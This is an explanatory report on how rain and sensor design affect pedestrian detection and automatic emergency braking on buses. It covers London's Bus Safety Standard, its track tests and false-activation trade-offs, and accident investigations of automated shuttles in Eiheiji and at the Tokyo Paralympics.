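Jiang and colleagues applied the measure to 1,231 images of a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian, taken on the Virginia Smart Roads at distances of 4 to 250 m. They ran five object detectors on the images without retraining them. The table shows the mean of the five results, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

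| Conditions | Car | Dummy pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80 m (60–105) | 22 m (14–27) |
| Rainy daylight | 61 m (43–87) | 19 m (8–35) |
| Rainy night | 23 m (4–37) | 12 m (5–24) |
| Rainy night with streetlights | 29 m (5–37) | 7 m (3–14) |

Even in clear daylight, the distance at which the detectors reliably found the pedestrian was little more than a quarter of that for the car. Many published rain tests use a car as the target, so their results are a poor guide to pedestrian detection. The distances are not directly comparable with a bus's stopping distance, because the average includes strict thresholds that an emergency braking system would not use. They are more useful for comparing conditions.

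Rain in daylight cut the average pedestrian detection distance by about 15%, but results varied widely between detectors. Grounding DINO's distance fell by 44%, while GLIP's rose by 26%. GLIP's gain probably reflects noise in a measure based on one dummy on one track, rather than any benefit from rain. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho to keep it dry, which in pilot tests produced a "halo" that made it easier to see. The researchers left the poncho on in the dry runs to keep the comparison fair, but a person in a dark coat would not have this halo and would probably be harder to detect.

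The night results are much worse, but rain may not be the main reason. The images include no dry night, so the effects of darkness and rain cannot be separated. Streetlights made the car easier to detect but the pedestrian harder to detect, which matters for buses because their stops are usually lit at night. Reflections on the wet road could explain the streetlight result, though the study did not test for them.

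It is also unclear how hard it was raining. Jiang and colleagues give a rate of 64 mm/h in the main text, citing Cowan and Stowe, but their supplement gives nominal rates of 20 mm/h, which they call heavy, and 40 mm/h, which they call excessive. The supplement's rates are close to those Cowan and Stowe published. The images probably come from the same test campaign. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence, and the poncho affected both.

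*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran five vision models on simulated driving scenes and measured how strongly they recognised a stop sign and how far they disagreed with each other. Fog and low sun impaired the models most, so rain is not necessarily the worst weather for a camera. Greater distance made every problem worse, and objects blocking the view made bad weather more harmful. A stop sign is easier to recognise than a person because it has a standard shape and colour and does not move.

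Their pass criterion is still useful for buses. The models' average confidence must be above a threshold while the sign is still farther away than the vehicle's stopping distance, calculated for the actual speed and road surface. A vehicle could fail because its detection range is too short or the road is too slippery.

### Complete cars braking in rain

Tests of whole cars cover everything from the sensor to the brakes, and they have produced mixed results. *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (AAA, 2021) describes the best-known one, which the American Automobile Association ran on four crossover cars. In simulated moderate to heavy rain, the cars collided in 17% of the automatic emergency braking runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph (Butcher, 2021, *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions*). A nozzle above the windscreen supplied the rain and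 the road and tyres stayed dry, so the test measured only the effect of water on the glass. On a wet road, the cars would also have had less grip.

Five years on, cars do better in moderate conditions. ADAC tested six models in a weather hall in Roding, Germany, in 2026, according to Kurier's *Tesla, BYD oder Mercedes*. Each car drove at 30 km/h (about 19 mph) towards a stationary car and towards a dummy pedestrian crossing its path at 5 km/h, in combinations of heavy rain, fog and glare. Interia's *Twoje auto hamuje samo?* gives the scores:

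| Car | Sensors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes CLA | Radar and camera | 92% |
| Nio EL6 | Lidar, radar and cameras | 88% |
| Tesla Model Y | Cameras only | 78% |
| Subaru Impreza | Stereo camera | 77% |
| VW T-Roc | Not given | 65% |
| BYD Seal | Not given | 38% |

The scores combine rain and fog, and dense fog was the harder condition. 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, from the company that supplied the dummies, notes that many cars could not reliably detect the pedestrian or the stationary car in dense fog. The Tesla had no trouble in rain and light fog, but no car passed every scenario. In light fog with rain, the winning Mercedes detected the crossing pedestrian and began to brake, then released the brakes for no apparent reason.

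These results might not hold for a bus. With a 0.5 s delay and braking at 0.7 g, a car needs about 9 m to stop from 30 km/h, so it can detect the dummy quite late and still pass. A bus braking at 0.3 g from 25 mph needs about three times that distance. A car could therefore score well in the hall with a detection range that would be too short for a bus.

The cars also responded differently when visibility was too poor for their sensors. The Subaru warned the driver of this and switched its system off in a controlled way, which ADAC considered exemplary. The BYD barely reacted in heavy rain and dense fog and gave no warning that its system was impaired. If a bus's automatic braking fails without warning, the driver may keep relying on it. A warning is even more important in a driverless vehicle, because the vehicle itself has to slow down or stop.

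Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has so far tested mainly in good conditions. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes how reliable performance outside ideal conditions became a core element of the 2026 rating. According to Interia, Euro NCAP plans to rely on manufacturers' data for bad weather. ADAC ran its tests partly to see whether that data could be trusted.

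### A 25 mph stop in heavy rain

The stopping formula can take account of the losses measured on the track. Suppose a bus's system detects a pedestrian standing in the road from 50 m away in clear weather, the distance the Washington State lidars covered. If the bus brakes at 0.3 g after a delay of 0.5 s, it needs 27 m to stop from 25 mph and 49 m from 35 mph.

| Loss of range | Range left | Bus at 25 mph | Bus at 35 mph | Highest speed that allows a stop |
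|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | Stops | Stops | 35 mph |
| 20% | 40 m | Stops | Hits at 17 mph | 31 mph |
| 40% | 30 m | Stops | Hits at 24 mph | 27 mph |
| 60% | 20 m | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 29 mph | 21 mph |

At 25 mph, the bus can lose about 46% of its detection range and still stop before it hits the person. A bus whose lidar follows the Virginia trend would stop with 3 m to spare in 40 mm/h rain, but one whose camera loses 60% of its range would hit the person. At 35 mph there is no margin even in dry weather, so any loss of range leads to a collision.

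A system's detection range in clear weather matters as much as the percentage of it lost in rain. A system that detects people at 100 m could lose 60% of that range and still stop from 25 mph with 13 m to spare. One that detects them at 30 m, closer to what general-purpose camera software managed in the Virginia images, could not stop in time after losing just over a tenth of its range. A requirement that limits only the percentage lost in rain would therefore be a poor safeguard.

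Rain that cuts detection range from 50 m to 30 m makes no difference, though, when someone steps out less than 2 s ahead of the bus, as in most of the fatal London collisions. Rain can still do harm by making detection less steady.

Many systems wait for several consecutive detections before they act, so that a single false reading does not trigger the brakes. Suppose a system takes 12 readings a second, as the Washington lidars did, and requires three detections in a row. If each reading has a 90% chance of detecting the person, this takes about 0.3 s on average. If rain lowers the chance to 50%, it takes about 1.2 s. The bus travels almost 10 m in the extra 0.9 s, which is nearly half of the warning time for a person 2 s away. These figures assume that the readings are independent. A drop on the lens can spoil many readings in a row, which would make the delay longer.

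### Wet grip and the comfort cap

Rain also makes the road slippery, but this matters less when a bus brakes gently. Vassilev and colleagues quote friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. The coefficient is roughly the maximum deceleration, in g, that the tyres can deliver. The low end of the wet or icy range is presumably for ice, and the figures are not specific to bus tyres.

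In the paper's worked example, a car travelling at 30 mph with a reaction time of 1 s needs 25.8 m to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 50.7 m on wet asphalt (0.25). The paper describes this as a comfortable stop, but its formula assumes the car uses nearly all the available grip. On the dry road that means braking at about 0.75 g, which would be uncomfortable for standing passengers. A bus limited to 0.3 g would need about 44 m on the dry road and about 51 m on the wet one, so rain would add about 15% to its stopping distance, whereas it nearly doubles the car's.

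The same comparison from 25 mph, with a delay of 0.5 s, shows where the limit changes:

| Friction coefficient | Stopping distance with a 0.3 g cap | Stopping distance using all the grip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (dry) | 27 m | 14 m |
| 0.6 (wet) | 27 m | 16 m |
| 0.4 (wet) | 27 m | 22 m |
| 0.25 (very slippery) | 31 m | 31 m |
| 0.1 (ice) | 69 m | 69 m |

A bus with the 0.3 g braking cap used in Washington State can brake up to that cap wherever the road offers more than 0.3 g of grip, and most of the quoted range for wet or icy asphalt lies above that. Its main danger in rain is therefore the loss of detection range, and grip limits its braking only on very slippery surfaces. For a bus whose braking peaks at 0.7 g or more, as the London prototype's did, the main danger is the loss of grip. Wet asphalt could not supply 0.7 g, so the bus's stopping distance would increase as soon as the road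 got wet.

Harder braking can make up for lost detection range. In the example above, a bus that detected a person at 20 m hit them at 14 mph. At 0.4 g it would hit them at about 8 mph, and at 0.6 g it would stop with almost 4 m to spare, if the tires had enough grip on the wet road. Harder braking would also put standing passengers at more risk, and the bus floor would be wet too. An operator that keeps the braking cap has to lower the speed instead, to about 21 mph in this case.

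Low grip is a bigger problem if the system times its braking for a dry road. Rahman and colleagues recorded this with a car approaching another vehicle that was moving at 20 km/h. On dry roads the test car, travelling at 60 km/h, began braking 13.7 to 14.9 m from the other vehicle and avoided it in all six runs. On snow it began braking at 13.2 m and collided. To match the other vehicle's speed in that distance, it needed to brake at about 0.48 g, which is easy on dry asphalt but usually impossible on snow. The sensors had worked, and the researchers attributed the crash mainly to brake control. The Washington system similarly overestimated how hard its bus would brake.

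The wet results are harder to interpret. In two runs at 60 km/h on a slightly wet road, the car began braking about 20 m from a stationary vehicle and hit it. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 0.70 g, so the water may have caused the collisions, but both test cars had generally failed at 50 to 60 km/h. The study included 78 runs in natural rain or snow, and most of those it analysed in detail were on snow. Water deep enough to lift the tyres off the road removes almost all grip, and no braking strategy can compensate for that.

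### Lens cleaning, sensor fusion and retraining

Cleaning the lens is the simplest remedy. Water-repellent coatings reduce the number of drops but do not stop them in continuous rain, and sprays wear off. Ultrasonic cleaners shake drops off the lens, but each unit costs more than 100 euros and serves only one camera. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) describes a system built for under 100 euros. A blower pushes air through tubes to a flat nozzle beside each lens, creating an air curtain that breaks up the drops and carries them away.

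The team tested the air curtain, which clears raindrops from the camera's view, on a research car in December rain. The software detected the pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry conditions, 8.3% in rain without the air curtain, and 41.6% in rain with it. The test was very small, with one camera, one compact detection model chosen partly for its speed, and 100 s of recording per condition. The paper gives neither the rainfall rate nor the distance to the pedestrian, so the figures cannot be converted into a detection range. The remaining misses with the air curtain are presumably due to drops it failed to clear, and to rain in the air and poor light, which cleaning cannot fix.

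Many bus cameras sit behind the windscreen, where the wipers clear water from the glass. Sensors mounted outside, like the Washington lidars under the bicycle rack, have no wipers.

Sensor fusion, or combining data from several sensors, helps because rain does not affect all of them equally. How much it helps depends on how the software combines the data. Suppose that in heavy rain the camera detects a person in 60% of readings and the radar in 80%. If the software brakes only when both detect the person, and their errors are independent, it detects the person in 48% of readings, fewer than either sensor alone. If it accepts a detection from either sensor, the rate rises to 92%, but it also acts on false alarms from both. Rain tends to make both sensors fail at the same moment, which lowers the 92%. Requiring agreement is attractive on a bus because needless stops hurt passengers, but rain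 reduces detection most under this rule.

Tests of real cars partly support this. In ADAC's tests, the Mercedes, with radar and camera, beat the two camera-only cars, but the Nio, which also had lidar, came second and reacted inadequately or not at all in dense fog. In closed-track tests of five vehicles, summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022), rain and ice still affected cars with radar and cameras, though less consistently than they affected the car that relied on vision alone.

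Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, studied longer-lasting sensor degradation for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Road grime and poor repairs to the panels in front of sensors greatly reduced the sensors' range. In tests of a complete vehicle with degraded sensors, some functions shut down, some got worse and others were unaffected, depending on how the software handled the poor signal and whether another sensor could take over. The researchers did not test rain, but a bus that runs all winter would collect both grime and water.

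Retraining the detection software on rainy images has the least evidence of the remedies, because none of these experiments retrained a detector and measured the gain. The closest evidence is from Cowan and Stowe's object camera, which lost 20% of its range when the other cameras lost at least 60%. They suggest that its detection software, built for driver assistance, may explain the difference, but that camera was detecting only a car. The five detectors in the Jiang study were trained on general photo collections, so a developer with plenty of rainy street footage should be able to get better results.

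Training can help software recognise a faint or blurred person, but not one completely hidden by a drop on the lens. Rainy footage with people in the road is expensive to collect and label, and it is hard to cover every combination of rain, light and clothing. Developers can generate artificial rain instead, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that training on synthetic data can worsen performance on real roads. *GSRAIN* used its artificial rain to test existing detectors, not to retrain them.

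## London's requirement for automatic braking on buses

London is the first city to require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on its buses, according to the National Road Safety Conference's *Bus Safety Standard*. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, did not wait for a national law. It set the requirement through its contracts with the companies that run its bus routes, such as Stagecoach, which specify what equipment new buses must have.

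Transport for London (TfL) launched its Bus Safety Standard in October 2018 and planned to bring in AEB by 2024, according to its *London's bus network to meet new world-leading Bus Safety Standard*. The standard encouraged AEB from 2020 and made it compulsory for new buses from 2024. TfL's *Bus Safety Standard 2* (2026), the roadmap for the next phase, defines a "preferred" date as when TfL expects the leading manufacturer to have a product, and a "required" date as when it expects several bus models to offer one. The rules cover only buses entering service, so AEB spreads as operators replace old vehicles.

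### The crashes TfL wanted to prevent

About two-thirds of the people killed in collisions with London buses are pedestrians. In 2018, Knight and colleagues at the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) finished the research behind the automatic emergency braking (AEB) requirement. In the 48 police files on fatal collisions they examined, 37 of the dead were pedestrians, and 30 of those were crossing in front of a bus moving at normal traffic speed. Most of the buses were travelling at 25 mph or less.

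As the opening section noted, the person usually became a recognisable danger less than 2 s before impact. In CCTV of 27 non-fatal collisions, the danger became recognisable 2 s before impact on average, and drivers reacted 1.1 s before. A system that started braking 0.5 s after the danger became recognisable would brake for 0.4 s longer than those drivers. At 5 metres per second squared (about 0.5 g), the extra braking would reduce the impact speed by another 4 or 5 mph.

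Passengers also get hurt when there is no collision. Knight and colleagues valued London's bus casualties from 2006 to 2015 using official monetary values for preventing each death or injury. Pedestrians hit while crossing ahead of a bus accounted for 24% of the total for deaths and serious injuries, and passengers hurt without a collision for 21%. With slight injuries included, the shares were 19% for these pedestrians and 27% for these passengers. AEB that braked too readily could therefore worsen a problem about as large as the one it was meant to reduce.

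### The track tests

One manufacturer lent TRL a prototype. TRL tested it with Euro NCAP's procedures for cars, then adapted the procedures for London. The pedestrian tests run at bus speeds of 10 to 50 km/h (6 to 31 mph). The impact point is how far across the front of the bus the dummy would be hit if the bus did not brake.

| Test | Target's speed | Impact point | Light | Share of pedestrian score |
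|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking from the kerb side | 5 km/h | 25% | Day and night | 55% |
| Adult walking from the kerb side | 5 km/h | 75% | Day and night | 37% |
| Adult running from the far side | 8 km/h | 50% | Day | 7% |
| Child emerging from behind parked vehicles | 5 km/h | 50% | Day | 2% |
| Cyclist riding ahead of the bus | 15–20 km/h | 25% and 50% | Day | Scored separately |

Another test uses a stationary car. The researchers suggested giving pedestrians 85% of the overall score, cars 10% and cyclists 5%. Euro NCAP's method also gives points for reducing impact speed, so a bus does not have to avoid every collision. TfL sets the binding requirements in its vehicle specification, which it keeps updating.

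The prototype avoided the dummy from 40 km/h in some crossing tests. It did best when the impact point was between 25% and 75% of the way across the front of the bus, and much worse near the edges. That is a serious weakness because many of the fatal London collisions involved the outer fifths of the front. None of the pedestrian tests has an impact point that far out. The prototype also barely slowed for a cyclist crossing its path at 15 km/h, which the researchers attributed to the sensors' narrow field of view and the cyclist's speed. The final tests include only cyclists travelling in the same direction as the bus.

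Knight and colleagues also left crowds out of the pedestrian tests they selected, each of which uses a single dummy. They had discussed a scenario from earlier European research in which one person steps out from a group standing near the road. They called it hazardous for both drivers and sensors, and thought that detecting the person could be particularly useful in London.

### Tests for needless braking

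TRL drove the prototype for 399 km on five London bus routes, with the system disconnected from the brakes, to find out what triggered it wrongly. It issued 17 braking commands, four of them too brief to have slowed the bus. Some commands had no obvious cause. Others came from pedestrians who started to cross and stopped, people on the kerb as the bus steered towards a stop, or vehicles pulling away ahead.

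The researchers turned two of these situations into track tests. In one, a dummy walks towards the bus's path but stops 0.6 to 0.9 m short. If the dummy stops 0.6 m away, the bus may brake, but it gets full points only if its deceleration stays below 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g). If the dummy stops farther away, the bus gets full points only if it doesn't brake.

In the other, the bus follows an S-shaped path, as if pulling in to a stop, and passes 0.2 m from a stationary pedestrian. If it brakes, it scores zero for the whole assessment. Reviewers pointed out that a manufacturer could pass by switching AEB off whenever the driver steered. TRL therefore added a matching test in which the pedestrian moves into the bus's path and the bus must brake. TRL had not tried this test when it published the procedure.

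### Weighing pedestrians against passengers

The researchers compared three braking limits, assuming that AEB would start braking at the same moment in each case. They estimated how many pedestrian casualties it would prevent each year if every London bus had it. The last column of the table gives the monetary value of preventing those casualties, based on the government values they used, which work out at about £1.84 million for a death, £207,000 for a serious injury and £16,000 for a slight one.

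| Hardest braking allowed | Deaths prevented | Serious injuries prevented | Slight injuries prevented | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² (0.92 g) | 2.6 | 33 | 83–89 | £12.9 million |
| 7 m/s² (0.71 g) | 2.4 | 31 | 75–80 | £12.0 million |
| 5 m/s² (0.51 g) | 2.2 | 30 | 34–70 | £11.1 million |

On these values, one death counts as much as about 115 slight injuries. Lowering the limit from 9 to 5 metres per second squared loses about £1.8 million of benefit a year, so it is worthwhile only if it spares passengers at least 110 slight injuries or their equivalent. The estimates depend on case-by-case judgements about a small sample, including 21 fatal collisions. The researchers judged that AEB would have prevented between two and ten of those 21 deaths.

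Automatic braking in real emergencies would add little harm on board. About 141 pedestrian collisions a year fit the scenario, and London buses carry an average of 19.3 people, so these collisions would involve about 2,700 passengers. Drivers in such collisions braked at an average of 2.9 metres per second squared, and the researchers estimated that this injured 0.7% of passengers. At 6 to 7 metres per second squared, the estimate was 2.5%. Even if AEB always braked that hard, it would add about 50 passenger injuries a year, valued at about £0.8 million if all were slight.

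Needless braking matters far more because it could happen anywhere. The researchers concluded that the strongest braking gave the best result, provided a bus made fewer than one false activation every 600,000 km. If London's 9,000 buses each ran for 12 hours a day at 12.9 km/h, the average speed in the road trial, the fleet would make about two needless stops a day at that limit, or 850 a year. If each stop hurt 2.5% of those on board, about 400 passengers would be injured a year, at a cost of at least £6.5 million. That is half the benefit, and at one false activation every 300,000 km the benefit would disappear.

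This rough calculation probably overstates the danger, because the injury percentages come from incidents in which somebody was hurt. In 2022 Dodd, Knight and colleagues redid the analysis in *Bus Safety Standard*, using over 1 million km of braking records instead of 400 km, and 300 CCTV incidents, almost four times as many as before. They found larger net benefits that depended much less on the false activation rate, and again favoured maximum braking. But the injuries AEB would cause passengers slightly outweighed those it would prevent, so the case for maximum braking depends on accepting a small loss for passengers in return for a large gain for people in the street.

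Passengers' balance also depends on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Dodd and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers stood unsupported on a treadmill that accelerated at 1 metre per second squared. When the acceleration built up at 1 metre per second cubed, 65% kept their balance. At 10 metres per second cubed, only 2.5% did. The TRL prototype reached 20 to 30 metres per second cubed. Engineers on board who were alert and holding on stayed upright easily, but that is little evidence of how someone walking to the stairs would fare. However, almost three-quarters of the falls in the London CCTV records happened in incidents with peaks of 5 metres per second squared or more, so gentle braking rarely causes reported injuries.

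### Proving one false activation in 600,000 km

Driving 600,000 km at 12.9 km/h takes about 46,500 hours, too long for any track test. Knight and colleagues suggested that manufacturers combine road data from the original car or truck system with detailed simulations of the bus version. They also suggested driving each version far enough to show that it can cover 600,000 km once without a false activation.

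Completing 600,000 km without a false activation is weak evidence that a system meets the limit. If false activations occur at random, a system that makes one every 300,000 km on average, twice the permitted rate, still has about a 14% chance of covering that distance without any. To be 95% confident that a system meets the limit, a manufacturer would need about 1.8 million km without a false activation.

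Dodd and colleagues set out several ways to relax the limit. One was to set a stricter rate for systems that brake harder and a more lenient one for those that brake gently. Another was to accept evidence from comparable cities. They warned that loosening the limit without also requiring better detection could fill the market with cheap systems that did little for pedestrians.

### Daylight, street lamps and no rain

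None of the selected tests includes rain or requires a wet road. All take place in daylight, and the two tests with an adult walking from the kerb are repeated at night under street lighting. The researchers chose scenarios by how much harm each type of collision caused in London, and earlier studies had found that most bus collisions happen in clear weather and good light. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but it leaves out conditions that are less common and more dangerous per kilometre.

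The tests covered darkness because 37% of the casualty value came from collisions on lit streets at night. The first test track had dimmer lights than Euro NCAP requires, and the prototype's camera failed to recognise the pedestrian dummy. The team aborted all but one of those runs, and in that one the bus avoided the dummy using radar alone. Knight and colleagues warned that a bus with a good night score might not perform as well on London streets darker than the test track.

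Rain would also reduce the benefit of a higher braking limit. If a bus travelling at 25 mph gets 1 s of warning and needs 0.5 s to start braking, it hits the person at about 19 mph with a limit of 5 metres per second squared, 15 mph with 7 and 11 mph with 9. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the tyres can deliver only about 4.9 metres per second squared, so the bus hits the person at about 19 mph with any of the three limits.

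The false activation limit is an average over all weather, so a bus could meet it despite performing poorly in rain. Suppose a bus covers a tenth of its distance in rain and brakes needlessly five times as often per kilometre there as in dry weather. It could meet the 600,000 km limit overall while making one false activation every 168,000 km in rain. Knight and colleagues advised that test mileage should represent London's traffic, but they did not specify how much of it should be in rain.

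### UN Regulation 131 and the city bus

UN Regulation 131 is the international rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB) for heavy vehicles. When TRL reviewed the available test procedures, only Euro NCAP's covered pedestrians, cyclists and cars, so London could not take the tests it needed from the regulation. The EU's version of the regulation included a false activation test, though, in which the vehicle drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 m apart and must neither warn nor brake.

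Heavy-vehicle systems of that period suited main roads. In earlier tests cited by Knight and colleagues, truck AEB did not work below about 15 km/h, but the best system avoided hitting a stationary car when approaching at 80 km/h. A London bus mainly needs a system that brakes for pedestrians at low speeds, because its typical fatal collision involves a pedestrian and a bus travelling at 25 mph or less.

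All TfL buses met the legal requirements, but Knight and colleagues knew of no city bus with AEB, which was already common on trucks and coaches. Volvo Buses' *Braking new ground* (2025) attributes this to the difficulty of braking a vehicle with unbelted and standing passengers. Volvo had sold AEB on coaches since 2015, a decade before its version for city buses.

### Compulsory since 2024, but still being introduced

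The first Volvo city buses with AEB were due to start running in London in autumn 2025, over a year after the requirement took effect. TfL planned to run them in "shadow mode", in which the system records what it would have done but cannot brake. Rachel Birrell, who manages bus safety development at TfL, said TfL would review the data with manufacturers before allowing the system to brake.

In July 2026, the trade journalist Paul Halford wrote in *Bus Safety Standard* (2026) that AEB was already standard on new TfL buses. A month earlier, TfL had said in its roadmap that it was still working with manufacturers to introduce the technology. Both could be true if new buses have AEB fitted but its automatic braking is still switched off. The roadmap gives no date for turning the braking on, and there are no published figures on how often London buses have braked automatically in passenger service.

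Volvo's system, City Brake, brakes in stages like most AEB and limits its braking to keep the risk to standing passengers low. It works only above 10 km/h, so it cannot help when a bus pulls away from a stop into someone standing in front of it.

Recent work with Volvo suggests that false activations remain hard to define and eliminate. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, classed 63 of 123 AEB activations on city buses as false. They counted an activation as false if the predicted collision was too far off or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 s. The second criterion is questionable because AEB is meant to help distracted drivers who fail to brake. Without it, 42 activations, or about a third, would count as false. Like the Washington State figure of 93.5%, this is a share of activations, so it cannot be used to check whether buses meet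 a limit set per kilometre.

The standard's casualty results also do not measure the effect of AEB, because the comparison ended before the first Volvo AEB buses were due. *TfL Bus Safety Programme* (Smith, Pallikarides and colleagues, 2026) compared routes with and without buses that had the standard's features. Between 2016/17 and 2023/24, casualties fell by 40.8% on routes with these buses and by 21.5% on the others. The gap shrank from 19.3 percentage points to 4.7 when the researchers compared three-year periods instead of single years. Even on every bus, AEB is expected to prevent only two or three pedestrian deaths a year, so casualty counts may take years to show an effect.

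TfL plans to require new buses from 2033 to have AEB that also works during turns. Braking in a turn is riskier for standing passengers, and TfL intends to study that risk before writing the tests. From the same year, new buses must also have a system that prevents them from pulling away when a pedestrian or cyclist is immediately in front. No vehicle on the market has this yet. TfL wants drivers to be able to override the system, because people standing close to the front of a bus at a busy stop could otherwise keep it from leaving.

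## Driverless shuttles among pedestrians and cyclists

London's track tests send one dummy at a time towards the bus, but automated shuttles already carry passengers on streets and paths where people walk, wait and cycle around them. Incidents in Eiheiji in central Japan, at the Tokyo Paralympics and in Columbus, Ohio, show how these shuttles can fail at under 8 mph. None of the three was officially attributed to the weather. Only the Eiheiji vehicle was running at Level 4, where the system does all the driving within its limits, while the other two had an operator on board.

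### The parked bicycle in Eiheiji

Eiheiji's vehicles are seven-seaters adapted from a Yamaha electric cart, according to METI, Japan's economy ministry. They run on a former railway line that is now a path for pedestrians and cyclists. *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可*, a summary from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), sets out the limits for an earlier Level 3 version. The carts followed a guide wire along about 2 km of the path at up to 12 km/h, and one remote operator looked after three carts. They could not run at night, in thick fog, or in rain or snow too heavy for the system to detect people nearby. The rain limit is not set as a rainfall rate, so someone or something has to notice that detection has failed before the limit can be applied.

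On 29 October 2023, five months after the Level 4 service opened, a cart travelling at about 4 km/h hit the pedal of a parked bicycle. The cart detected the contact and made an emergency stop, and none of the four passengers was hurt. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the town's investigation found the camera had failed to recognise the bicycle, although another sensor unit had. The 2020 version of the cart used a lidar and a stereo camera to detect obstacles and a bumper switch to stop on impact, according to MLIT's outline of the trial service, *福井県永平寺町における無人自動運転移動サービスの試験運行の概要*.

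With a 0.5 s delay and braking at 0.3 g, a cart needs less than 0.8 m to stop from 4 km/h, so detection range was not the problem. The more likely weak point is how the software combined data from its sensors. Braking only when both sensors detect an obstacle would produce this collision, but braking when either one does would also stop the cart for many of the plants and posts beside the path.

MLIT's *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a briefing for towns planning automated services, lists insufficient training of the image-recognition software among the factors behind incidents in Japanese trials. The list names no towns, though Eiheiji fits the description. The briefing advises against relying on AI alone where a vehicle must reliably detect an open-ended range of things.

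Detection software learns from example pictures, so it may miss even a common object like a bicycle when it appears at an unfamiliar angle. A bicycle seen end-on is a thin upright shape, quite unlike one seen from the side. A person crouching to fix a chain or bent over a pushchair also looks quite unlike someone standing. Developers can add pictures of each case they think of, but the next failure will probably come from one they didn't think of. The town improved the carts' visual recognition and reopened the service in March 2024, according to Arab News Japan.

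### The e-Palette at a crossing in the Paralympic village

Toyota's e-Palette is an electric shuttle 5.3 m long. In the athletes' village it carried up to 14 people at no more than 19 km/h, along a path that Toyota had programmed. The software steered, accelerated and braked. An operator on board had to watch the surroundings and could press GO, SLOW DOWN or an emergency stop, but could not steer or accelerate while the software was driving.

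On the afternoon of 26 August 2021, in clear weather and on a dry road, an e-Palette turned right at a T-junction without traffic lights. A visually impaired judo athlete walked onto the crossing and into its left side. He injured his left foot and had to withdraw from his event, BBC's *Tokyo 2020* reported. The fullest account is *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), by Japan's investigation committee for automated vehicle accidents (自動運転車事故調査委員会).

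The sensors could detect objects over a wide area, but the software braked only for objects inside certain zones:

- the vehicle's path, plus about 0.3 m on either side;
- a margin of 0.5 m around the vehicle, except behind it;
- a pedestrian crossing ahead and the pavement next to it.

If someone was in the crossing zone, the shuttle slowed, stopped before the crossing and waited until the operator pressed GO. Pressing GO excluded the pavement from the zone. Otherwise the shuttle might never have left, because guides and bystanders could be standing on the pavement all day.

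The vehicle's log and cameras allowed the committee to reconstruct the sequence:

| Time before standstill | Event |
|---|---|
| 28.1 s | The sensors detect someone else near the crossing, and the shuttle later brakes gently |
| 9.1 s | The operator presses GO just before the shuttle comes to a halt |
| 5 s | The operator looks towards the athlete, who is on the pavement |
| 4 s | The shuttle enters the crossing, and the athlete turns towards it |
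| 2.2 s | The operator presses SLOW DOWN |
| 1.3 s | The athlete is within 0.5 m of the side, and the system starts normal braking |
| 1.0 s | The athlete is within 0.3 m, and the system starts emergency braking |
| 0 s | The shuttle stops, after the contact |
| 0.9 s after | The operator presses the emergency stop |

For about 8 s after the operator pressed GO, the software ignored the stretch of pavement where the athlete was walking. At about 1.2 m/s, he could cross the 0.5 m side margin in roughly 0.4 s, but the shuttle needed another 1.3 s to stop. A margin that gave 1.3 s of warning at his pace would be about 1.5 m wide and would include many people waiting at a kerb. Toyota had kept the margin narrow to avoid needless braking.

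SLOW DOWN also took effect late. For about 0.6 s after the operator pressed it, the shuttle kept accelerating, from 6.1 to 6.3 km/h, because the software eased from acceleration into braking for the passengers' comfort. It travelled about a metre in that time, which left less distance to the man outside, even though the shuttle was moving only slightly faster than he was.

The committee considered it reasonable to leave the decision at the crossing to the operator. It knew of no standard technology, as of October 2019, that could fully predict whether someone on the pavement would step onto a crossing. But pressing GO cancelled the protection for everyone on the pavement, including people who had not yet arrived. A narrower rule might have ignored only people who were standing still when the operator pressed GO. The athlete was walking, so the system would have kept tracking him, but the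 shuttle would also have made extra stops for people who were only walking past.

His behaviour was also hard to interpret. He was looking down and held his white cane reversed instead of out in front of him. He gave no sign of noticing the shuttle and did not pause at the kerb.

### Two ideas of who had priority

The first cause the committee listed was that the operator predicted the athlete's path too late. The athlete's change of direction made his intention foreseeable about 4 s before standstill. After allowing 0.6 to 1 s for a normal reaction, the committee estimated the delay at roughly 0.8 to 1.2 s.

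The operator had some reason to expect the athlete to stop, because a guide at the junction was holding out an arm with a baton to keep pedestrians back. The guide's employer had taught staff to stop pedestrians for the shuttles, because the organisers' manual gave the shuttles priority. Toyota and the organisers understood this to mean priority over other vehicles, not over pedestrians. The guide had seen the athlete coming but could not tell that he was visually impaired, expected him to see the raised arm, and did not call out. Toyota's software left the decision to the operator, who apparently trusted the guide.

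Toyota had asked for traffic lights at every crossing, but the organisers declined because of the cost and the lack of a power supply. Toyota also thought this junction needed six guides, but only two were on duty that day.

The design of the emergency stop may also have mattered, because operators might try a milder control first to avoid its consequences. It cut all power to the vehicle, the control room then sent every other shuttle to the nearest stop, and a specialist had to come and restart the halted one. Operators still used it 42 times during the Olympic period and three times during the Paralympic one, including this case. The committee could not ask this operator about the choice or interview the athlete or the guide.

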